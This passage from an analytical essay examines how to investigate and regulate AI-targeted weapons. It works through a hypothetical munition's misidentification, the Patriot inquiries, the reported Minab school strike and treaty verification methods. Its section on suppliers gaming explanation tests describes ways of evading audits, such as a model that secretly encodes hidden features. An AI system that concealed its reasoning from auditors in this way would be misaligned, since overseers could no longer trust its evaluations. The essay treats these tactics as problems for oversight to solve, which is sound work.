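The investigators first secure the logs, which include the frames and scores the munition transmitted, its position, the quality of the link and the operator's commands. They copy these from the ground station before the next mission overwrites them, and calculate a hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents. They should also take statements from the commander and the operator before either learns what the engineers have found. People can sincerely explain choices they never made, so the investigators have to compare the statements with the timestamped logs.

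Next, the investigators identify which version of the detector the munition was running. The crew may be wrong about this if an update reached only some of the unit's munitions. A hash of the weights, recorded at launch, would identify the version. The investigators also need the threshold and the code that resizes and brightens each frame, because a change to either can determine whether the munition dives.

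They then run the same weights on the frame that triggered the dive. If the logged score is 0.86 and the replay also gives 0.86, the detector was working as built. A very different result suggests the wrong version, an altered image or a hardware fault. The operator's video is a poor substitute for the original frame because the munition compresses it before sending it. A replay of the compressed picture might give 0.77. If the log lacked the original score, investigators couldn't tell whether the munition had dived on a score below its threshold of 0.80 or the compression had lowered the score.

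Investigators need an explanation method to find out what raised the score. Suppose engineers edit the frame so that the ground is dry, and the score falls from 0.86 to 0.71. If they remove the pipes instead, it falls to 0.64, and with both changes it falls to 0.20. Either change alone would have prevented the dive, so it is equally true that the mud caused the strike and that the pipes did.

Edited pictures can mislead, so the engineers also need real ones. They might find that the detector wrongly marks 27 of 300 lorries carrying pipes on wet ground, but only 2 of 300 carrying pipes on dry ground and 1 of 300 empty lorries on wet ground. The army could then keep the munition away from wet building sites, even if nobody knows how the network combines the two cues.

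The investigators compare this 9 per cent failure rate with the test records. Suppose the testers made 3,000 passes over civilian vehicles without a false alarm, but only 12 of them were over lorries with long loads on wet ground. If the passes were independent, the chance of no false alarm in all 12 was 0.91¹², or about one in three. With 32 such passes, the testers would have had a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one false alarm.

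Finally, the investigators examine the human decisions. They need to know whether the operating limits allowed flights over wet farmland, whether anyone had reported traffic to the building site, and why the commander chose that search area. If the link was working, they also need to know what the operator's screen showed during the six seconds when the operator could have stopped the dive.

### When the munition leaves no record

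If jamming cuts the link, the explosion probably destroys the only copy of the frame. The table shows what each step requires and what investigators can still do without data from the munition.

| Step | Stored data needed | Explanation method needed? | If the munition sent nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure the logs | Frames, scores, positions, commands | No | Only the ground station's own records remain |
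| Identify the detector | Hash of the weights, threshold, other settings | No | Possible if the unit recorded what it loaded |
| Replay the frame | Original frame and exact software version | No | Impossible |
| Vary the frame | Original frame and exact software version | Yes | Possible only with substitute pictures |
| Compare with tests | Test results and description of the training data | No, but a suspected cause narrows the search | Possible |
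| Examine human decisions | Orders, messages, screen recordings, statements | No | Mostly possible |

The engineers could make substitute pictures by parking a similar lorry on the same track and photographing it from the likely angle of approach. If the detector's scores for this lorry range from 0.35 to 0.90 as the light changes, a detector error is a plausible cause of the strike, but a guidance fault remains possible.

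The munition could avoid much of this loss by transmitting the frame that triggered the dive. At one byte per number, an uncompressed frame of 640 by 640 pixels is about 9.8 million bits. A link with spare capacity of five million bits per second could send it in two seconds, well within the eight-second dive. Sending only the part of the image inside the box would be faster, but investigators could not then test the effect of the mud around the lorry.

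A ministry could bar the munition from diving until the ground station had received the frame, but then the munition could not attack while the enemy was jamming the radio. If the ministry allows attacks without a radio link, it accepts that it may never find the cause of some wrong strikes, and whoever approves such flights should have to justify that risk beforehand.

Self-destruction also erases the records of near misses. A munition that runs out of time may have passed a tractor that scored 0.79. With that frame, engineers could have investigated the problem before anyone died.

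### Cause, foreseeability and responsibility

Suppose the investigators have proved that the pipes and the mud together raised the score. A perfectly faithful explanation of the 0.86 would still be the same in at least three different cases. The manufacturer may have seen the same false alarm in its own tests and left it out of the file. The reviewer may have prohibited flights over wet farmland, and the commander launched one anyway. Or everyone may have tested and planned with reasonable care, but nobody thought of pipes.

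To decide whether the failure was foreseeable, the investigators need documents from before the strike, such as test reports, warnings from other units and the description of the training data. An explanation produced after the strike can make the mistake look more obvious than it was. The 32 passes over lorries loaded with pipes would have taken little effort, but so would 32 passes for any one of several hundred other loads. The investigators should therefore ask whether the testers had any reason to choose pipes, for example because they resemble gun barrels or because the army expected to fight near building sites.

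Responsibility depends on who had which duties, and experiments on the detector can't establish that. The law does not punish a reasonable mistake, so even a well-understood failure may not be a crime. A commander who knowingly launched the munition into a prohibited area can be at fault even if the engineers never learn why it chose the lorry. Pakistan argued in Geneva that accountability requires traceability and explainability. That claim is too strong for a commander who ignored a limit. It is more persuasive for the manufacturer and the reviewer, because investigators who don't know what the fault was can hardly tell whether better tests would have revealed it.

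### The Patriot inquiries of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado in March 2003 and a US Navy F/A-18 in April, killing the three people aboard the two aircraft. In 2004 the British Ministry of Defence published a summary of its board of inquiry's findings on the Tornado. The board found that the Patriot had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile heading for the battery. The system's criteria for such missiles were very broad because they covered many types from around the world, and the Tornado met them as it descended towards its base.

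Because people had written those criteria, the board was able to compare the flight path with them and recommend tighter ones based on the missiles Iraq was likely to have. The example munition has no written criterion for "armoured vehicle" that investigators can compare with the lorry, so they have to infer one from hundreds of pictures.

Even with readable criteria, the board had to infer why the Tornado had also failed to reply to the radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically. It concluded that a power failure was the most likely reason.

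The criteria also did not explain why the crew fired. The crew had about a minute to decide and had trained on generic threats, with little practice in spotting false alarms. Their battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, which limited contact with headquarters. A US Defense Science Board task force that reviewed the Patriot's performance in the war reported in 2005 that the system operated largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust the software. The investigators could explain the classification completely and still have to divide responsibility among the people who set the criteria, trained the crew, sent the battery to war without its communications equipment and fired the missile.

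### The school in Minab

The strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026 involved a targeting aid, not an autonomous weapon. Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, reports that two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school on the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, says the strike killed 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Iranian officials count more than 175 dead.

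An initial American military inquiry found that US forces were probably responsible for the strike on the Iranian school, according to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026). The US government has not publicly accepted this finding. President Trump said in March that Iran might have Tomahawks of its own, but no American official has offered evidence for this, according to The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*.

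The building had once been part of the neighbouring Revolutionary Guard base, according to an Associated Press assessment cited by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Satellite images suggest that walls and separate entrances had cut it off from the base by 2017, and a 2018 image shows a football pitch and playground markings. American databases still listed the compound as a military site.

Most of what the public knows about the causes comes from officials who described an unreleased Pentagon review to Bloomberg. Torpey relays Bloomberg's findings. Staff entered the site and other candidate targets into the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines intelligence and recommends targets. Maven recommended the site for the first day. The officials blamed bad intelligence, old satellite images and too much reliance on Maven. Some users had expected Maven to flag stale or contradictory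 records, though it is unclear why.

O'Connor's summary of the press reports also includes ignored warnings, but the best-documented warning may never have reached anyone who could act on it. An analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, and the people who prepared the strike never saw the remarks.

Palantir denies that its software was at fault. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that there was no evidence for this and that the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". People familiar with the contracts said the government is primarily responsible for data quality. After the strike, Palantir added features that check the intelligence again and flag inconsistencies. These additions suggest such checks were feasible, but don't prove that Palantir had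 a duty to provide them earlier.

In their reported statements, no official describes a neural network mistaking a picture of the school for a military building. If the database listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, a faithful explanation of Maven's recommendation might contain little more than that entry. Investigators would learn more by correcting the entry and running the same target list again. If Maven then dropped the school, the old record would have been a necessary cause of the recommendation, though people could still have caught the error. If Maven still recommended the school, engineers would have to look for a fault in the software.

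Over-reliance is a claim about people, so the investigators need different evidence for it. They could check how long each user spent on the Minab file, whether anyone opened recent images, and what instructors had promised users about stale records. Maven cut the time needed to prepare a target list from hours to minutes, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Users may have had too little time to check the site even if they distrusted the software.

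The evidence of a software fault is much weaker than the evidence that someone could have foreseen the error, which includes the analyst's remarks, the satellite images, the school's website and its listing on Google Maps. In September, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had failed in its duty to verify the target and had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The mission reached that conclusion without a public explanation of Maven's output.

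The Pentagon has not released its own findings. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports that investigators began interviewing service members after the inquiry opened in March, and that a related intelligence review was delayed. In July more than two dozen senators demanded an unclassified account, and a Pentagon official replied that the investigation was continuing. By September, officials had told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported in October that the department would withhold it until after the November elections. It was still unreleased on 26 November, according to O'Connor.

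### Who controls the records

Armed forces have good reasons for secrecy. In *Through a Glass, Darkly*, Marijan (2025) warns that disclosing too much about how a military AI system works could show an enemy how to corrupt its data or interfere with it. She distinguishes internal transparency, which lets a military's own personnel understand a system, from external transparency. She thinks outside audits are unlikely.

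An army could still publish a good deal about the lorry without helping an enemy much. It could disclose that the detector mistook a loaded lorry for a tank, whether its testers had seen similar errors, and which flights it has since prohibited. It could keep secret the weights, the images and perhaps the exact combination of pipes and mud, which an enemy might use to make decoys. The senators made a similar request about Minab. They asked for an unclassified version of the findings and a plan to prevent another such strike.

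Even the army's own investigators may lack access to the records if the munition's manufacturer keeps old versions of the detector on its own servers and deletes them after an update, or insists on running the replay itself. The purchase contract should require a copy of every version, with its test results and the software needed to run it, in an archive that the manufacturer cannot change. The investigators also need engineers who don't depend on the manufacturer for their next job. According to Torpey, several former senior officers now work for Palantir, some of them with high-level clearances at the headquarters of the command that directed the war.

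Someone also has to want to know why the strike went wrong. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", rather than whether a human or a machine decides. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary, objects that no rule requires the Pentagon to pause, commission an independent audit or give a public account after grave civilian harm. The Pentagon made Maven a formal, long-term programme in March, the month after the strike.

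The Geneva draft would have done little to open such inquiries to outsiders, because a government could apparently have complied by holding an inquiry without publishing the result. According to the United Nations transcript, one paragraph required states to have effective internal mechanisms for investigating their own use of autonomous weapons. Russia wanted to delete the paragraph, calling it interference in domestic affairs. Pakistan replied that customary law already requires states to investigate credible allegations of serious violations, and that the paragraph left the form of the mechanism entirely to each state.

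## Applying four possible rules to the same weapons

An inquiry cannot help the people a weapon has already killed, so most proposals concern what armies may launch. The four rules below simplify suggestions by states and researchers.

1. Design rule: only models that are interpretable by design may select targets.
2. Explanation rule: every engagement must come with an explanation from a method that has passed tests of faithfulness.
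3. Foresight rule: people may use a weapon only if they can anticipate and limit its effects, whatever evidence they rely on.
4. Testing rule: a weapon may attack only within operating limits in which testers have found an acceptable error rate, and it must log whatever investigators need to reconstruct the engagement.

The table applies these rules to an anti-radiation missile, a ship's close-in defence gun, the example munition, and a hypothetical drone that searches for and attacks people carrying rifles. Drones that hunt people may already exist. *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025) cites a 2021 UN report alleging that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 in Libya "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating soldiers. The head of Turkey's defence industry agency denied this, but acknowledged that Turkish systems could use the technology.

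| Weapon | Design rule | Explanation rule | Foresight rule | Testing rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-radiation missile | Permits | Permits, if a written criterion counts as an explanation | Permits where users know which radars are likely to transmit | Permits only if the missile sends back a record |
| Close-in gun | Permits | Permits, if a written criterion counts as an explanation | Permits away from civilian air traffic | Permits within tested limits |
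| Example munition | Bans | Depends on how strict the tests are | Permits in some places | Permits in tested conditions with a working radio link |
| Rifle-seeking drone | Permits, if its detector is interpretable | Depends on how strict the tests are | Bans almost everywhere | Permits, if testers count only correct labels |

### Where each rule goes wrong

The design rule would ban the munition even if it had hit no civilian vehicles in thousands of varied desert trials. It would permit the drone if the detector worked from readable concepts such as "person" and "rifle". Investigators would then know why the drone had attacked someone, but a hunter, a police officer or a soldier trying to surrender could meet the same criteria. A weapon can also be easy to explain but indiscriminate. Kwik and Van Engers cite the M-87 Orkan, a rocket launcher that the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal regarded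 as indiscriminate because its users could not direct it at specific targets in Zagreb.

The effect of the explanation rule depends on which tests the explanation method must pass. The munition could comply if the rule required only the weight-randomisation test, which Grad-CAM passes, but probably not if the method also had to reveal a planted background blur. Even with strict tests, the rule requires only that the explanation be faithful, not that the reason be good. If a map correctly showed that mud had raised a tractor's score, the munition would comply with the rule even while diving at the tractor. Drafters could also require an acceptable reason, but then a person or a program would have to judge the reason before impact. They would also have to let a written criterion count as an explanation, or the rule would ban the missile and the gun, which have no separate explanation method.

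The foresight rule handles most of these cases better because it applies to individual attacks. For example, a commander could fire the missile only where civilian radars are unlikely to be transmitting. The rule would exclude the drone almost everywhere, since nobody can predict before launch which of the people it finds will be surrendering. Its main weakness is that the attacking state decides whether its own forecast is good enough. It would also permit an accurate munition whose makers could never find the cause of a wrong strike.

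Under the testing rule, outsiders could at least compare an attack with a stated limit. But the rule would ban any anti-radiation missile that sends nothing back, however easy its choices are to explain, and would forbid using the munition whenever the enemy jams its link. It could also permit the drone, because testers might count every correctly recognised rifle as a success, and no test of labels can establish whether a person is a lawful target. The ICRC's proposed ban on weapons triggered by a person's presence would exclude the drone directly, which seems safer than relying on a rule about explanations or error rates.

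A paper from the Asser Institute supports the logging requirement despite the burden it imposes. It argues that many failures of military AI become apparent only after they have harmed civilians, and that humanitarian law requires armies to take all feasible steps to prevent them from happening again.

### When the explainable weapon is less accurate

Suppose a manufacturer offers two versions of the munition's detector. The ordinary network mistakes 0.2 per cent of civilian vehicles for targets and the interpretable one 0.5 per cent. If an army launches 500 munitions and each passes 20 civilian vehicles, it can expect about 20 wrong strikes with the ordinary network and 48 with the interpretable one. The design rule would require the army to use the interpretable version, even though it would hit about 28 more civilian vehicles.

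The manufacturer should first have to show that the gap exists. Kwik and Van Engers (2023), in *Performance or Explainability?*, assume that it often does. They argue that humanitarian law sets minimums for performance and explainability, and that performance should take priority once a weapon meets both.

Suppose a detector is explainable enough if engineers can trace the cause of a false alarm, and they can do this for both detectors. If both are also accurate enough, the army should choose the ordinary network. A third detector with a false-alarm rate of only 0.1 per cent would cause about 10 wrong strikes instead of 20, but the army would have to reject it if nobody could trace its mistakes. Rejecting it could be worthwhile if tracing and correcting faults prevented more than 10 wrong strikes in later campaigns.

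The guidelines in *Performance or Explainability?* are qualitative, so states would still have to set the minimums. In their earlier article, Kwik and Van Engers urged states to consider what standard of reliability, perhaps numerical, would be acceptable for opaque AI.

Supporters of the design rule can reply that the rate of 0.2 per cent is valid only for the conditions in the trials. Let q be the share of passes that take place in other conditions, and u the ordinary network's false-alarm rate there. If the interpretable version keeps its rate of 0.5 per cent everywhere, the ordinary network is worse overall when

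(1 − q) × 0.2% + q × u > 0.5%

If a tenth of the passes are in untested conditions, the ordinary network is worse once u exceeds 3.2 per cent. A network that mistakes one tractor in twenty (5 per cent) for a target on wet mud would therefore be worse. If only 2 per cent of the passes are in untested conditions, u would have to exceed 15.2 per cent for the ordinary network to be worse.

This reply assumes that the interpretable version's rate doesn't rise in unfamiliar conditions, which nobody has tested either. In low evening light, that version might mistake a shadow for a gun barrel. Engineers who can read its criteria are more likely to anticipate such mistakes, but they may miss some. An army can also reduce q by keeping the munition within its operating limits, so the reply supports the testing rule at least as much as the design rule. But the army can't reduce q to zero, because the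 enemy can invent a new disguise within those limits.

### Checking another state's weapons

Arms control inspectors have usually had something physical to measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives the example of two Russian missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, that looked identical from outside. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned only the SS-20, and inspectors told the two apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz see no comparable measurement for AI, and think research into the inner workings of networks has not yet produced evidence that all experts would accept.

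Inspectors could open the munition and examine its hardware. *AI Verification*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests checking whether a system contains AI chips and which subsystems they control. This might show that a chip controls the targeting, but the same chip could run an interpretable network or an opaque one. Reading the software would reveal more than most armies would accept. Even if an army allowed this, *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) points out that the owner could quickly upload a different version after the inspection.

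A state could prove some claims about a secret network with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. The state would first publish a commitment to its detector's weights, a code that hides the weights but matches no others. An international body would then choose the test pictures, so the state could not have trained the committed detector on them. The state would run the detector on the pictures and prove that the committed weights had produced the reported results. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) describes proofs of this kind and a later check that the model in use has the same weights.

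Such proofs suit the testing rule best. They could also help inspectors with the design rule, since most of them reveal the network's architecture, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that developers often treat the architecture as highly sensitive. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) proved a different property, that a network with about 2.9 million weights gives the same label to every image within a small distance of a chosen one. Its system took five minutes to produce a proof and ten seconds to check it. The munition's detector is about seven times larger. The property also would not satisfy a reviewer, because a network that calls a tractor a tank still has it if the label stays the same after any tiny change to the pixels.

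A proof about a file of weights also doesn't show that the munition carries that file. Altmann therefore proposes checking attacks afterwards. Each state would keep its own records and give a treaty organisation only their hash codes. Months later, when the records were no longer useful to an enemy, the organisation could request the originals for some attacks and recalculate the codes to see whether anyone had altered the data. A weapon that destroys itself would send its data to the control station before the attack. ICRAC (2018), a group of researchers who study robot arms control, proposed a similar system of tamper-proof records.

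Altmann would exempt automatic close-in guns such as the American Phalanx from his proposed ban. He designed his scheme to prove that a person had controlled each attack. To enforce the testing rule, the records would instead have to contain the munition's position, the frame that triggered the attack, the score and a hash of the network's weights. The organisation could then check whether the munition had stayed within its limits. But matching hash codes show only that the record hasn't changed since the state made it. A state could leave out an attack or enter false data from the start.

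Other states could catch some of these omissions by examining wrecks. Kallenborn points out that recovered drones may contain flight logs and images, and that a drone with no means of receiving commands was probably autonomous. If investigators could extract the weights from an unexploded munition, they could compare them with the state's commitment, but encryption or a self-destruct device might prevent the extraction.

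According to Uppsala University (2026), nearly 40 per cent of arms control agreements have no oversight at all, which it considers fragile when trust is deteriorating. States may also leave formal powers unused. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows "challenge inspections", but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* reports that nobody has ever conducted one.

### How suppliers could game the tests

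Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, distinguish cooperative contexts from adversarial ones. Engineers debugging their own detector are in a cooperative context and want the most informative explanation. In an adversarial context, a bank that has refused someone a loan wants an explanation that the applicant can't use against it, and it can choose among many methods and settings to get one. The paper's technical argument concerns tabular data, but a supplier seeking a weapons contract has a similar motive and at least as many options.

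Suppose the supplier tries 20 independent combinations of method and settings, and each has a 10 per cent chance of passing the faithfulness tests by luck. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. The reviewer can prevent these repeated attempts by fixing the method and settings before anyone sees the results.

A supplier could also calculate the explanations from a different, better-behaved network. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) prevents this with a commitment to the network's weights and a zero-knowledge proof that the explanation follows from them. A proof took up to a minute and a half for networks simpler than an image detector, so the munition could not produce one during an eight-second dive. The proof also shows only that the supplier followed the explanation method correctly, so it would be valid even if the method produced unfaithful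 maps.

Bordt and colleagues argue that examiners would usually do better to test a model's decisions directly than to test its explanations. They add that a regulator unwilling to leave the owner of an opaque model any discretion has to forbid the model. Their argument therefore counts against the explanation rule but supports either the design rule or the testing rule, depending on how much discretion states will tolerate.

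Suppliers could exploit those rules as well. Under the design rule, a supplier could offer a concept bottleneck model whose "turret" score secretly carries information about mud. Under the testing rule, it could choose easy scenes or count every video frame as a separate trial. Marijan warns that developers can manipulate the self-certification they offer to armed forces. Manipulation would be much harder if independent testers used pictures the supplier had never seen. The foresight rule includes no test, so a state can simply assert that it foresaw the effects.

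### Whether to include targeting aids

A ministry could escape a rule that covers only autonomous weapons by adding an "approve" button to the operator's screen. The detector would then count as a targeting aid, even if the operator had six seconds to decide and approved nearly everything. An article in Lawfare argues that fears about unpredictable autonomous weapons also apply to supervised ones, because nobody can guarantee careful supervision. Marijan describes concern about the Israeli software that generated targets in Gaza. Israel says it did not use the software to select targets without human involvement.

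Extending the design rule to all targeting software could do harm, because it might ban an opaque network that only warns planners of a possible school or ambulance. Nobody would attack anything because of such a warning. The explanation rule makes more sense for a targeting aid than for the munition, since an analyst often has time to check the stated reason. But analysts may not need a full account of the software. Marijan quotes an Israeli colonel who was sometimes satisfied "with traceability, not explainability". If an aid recommends a building because of an old database entry, as may have happened in Minab, seeing the entry's source and date could be enough for an analyst to stop the strike.

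The testing rule could cover decision aids if it also required testers to measure the decisions of people using the software, not just the software's accuracy.

### The best arguments for and against a ban

Supporters of a ban on unexplained weapons can accept that some opaque detectors do very well in trials and still argue that, in war, the enemy will look for conditions the trials left out. Hundreds of identical munitions may then make the same mistake before anyone discovers the cause. Kwik and Van Engers also warn that opacity could shield users and designers from responsibility by keeping them ignorant, since the law rarely punishes people for results they could not foresee. A ban would give manufacturers a strong reason to investigate their detectors before selling them.

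There is also an argument for acting early. Altmann wrote in 2024 that armies did not yet depend on weapons that search an area for targets, but that the chance for a preventive ban might pass within a few years. *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, which Stop Killer Robots published during the November 2026 conference, is evidence of wide support for a treaty, though not necessarily for one that requires explanations.

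The best argument against a ban is that civilians benefit from fewer wrong strikes, whether or not anyone can explain the correct ones. An army without the munition may fire artillery into the same field instead. *Beyond the Ban* describes "techno-optimists" who expect autonomous weapons to comply with humanitarian law eventually and to make armed conflict less violent. Opponents of a ban can also argue that a state that obeyed the design rule might give up its most accurate weapon while a rival secretly kept its own. This objection is weaker against the testing rule, because records and wrecks would give other states at least some evidence of a violation.

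Much of this disagreement depends on whether interpretable detectors make fewer mistakes in unfamiliar conditions, and states could fund an experiment to find out. Independent testers would try several detectors of each kind with terrain, weather and disguises that none of the developers had seen. If the ordinary networks still hit fewer civilian vehicles, supporters of the design rule would have to argue that the need to find and correct faults and hold people responsible justifies the extra deaths. Opponents would lose their best argument if the interpretable detectors hit fewer.
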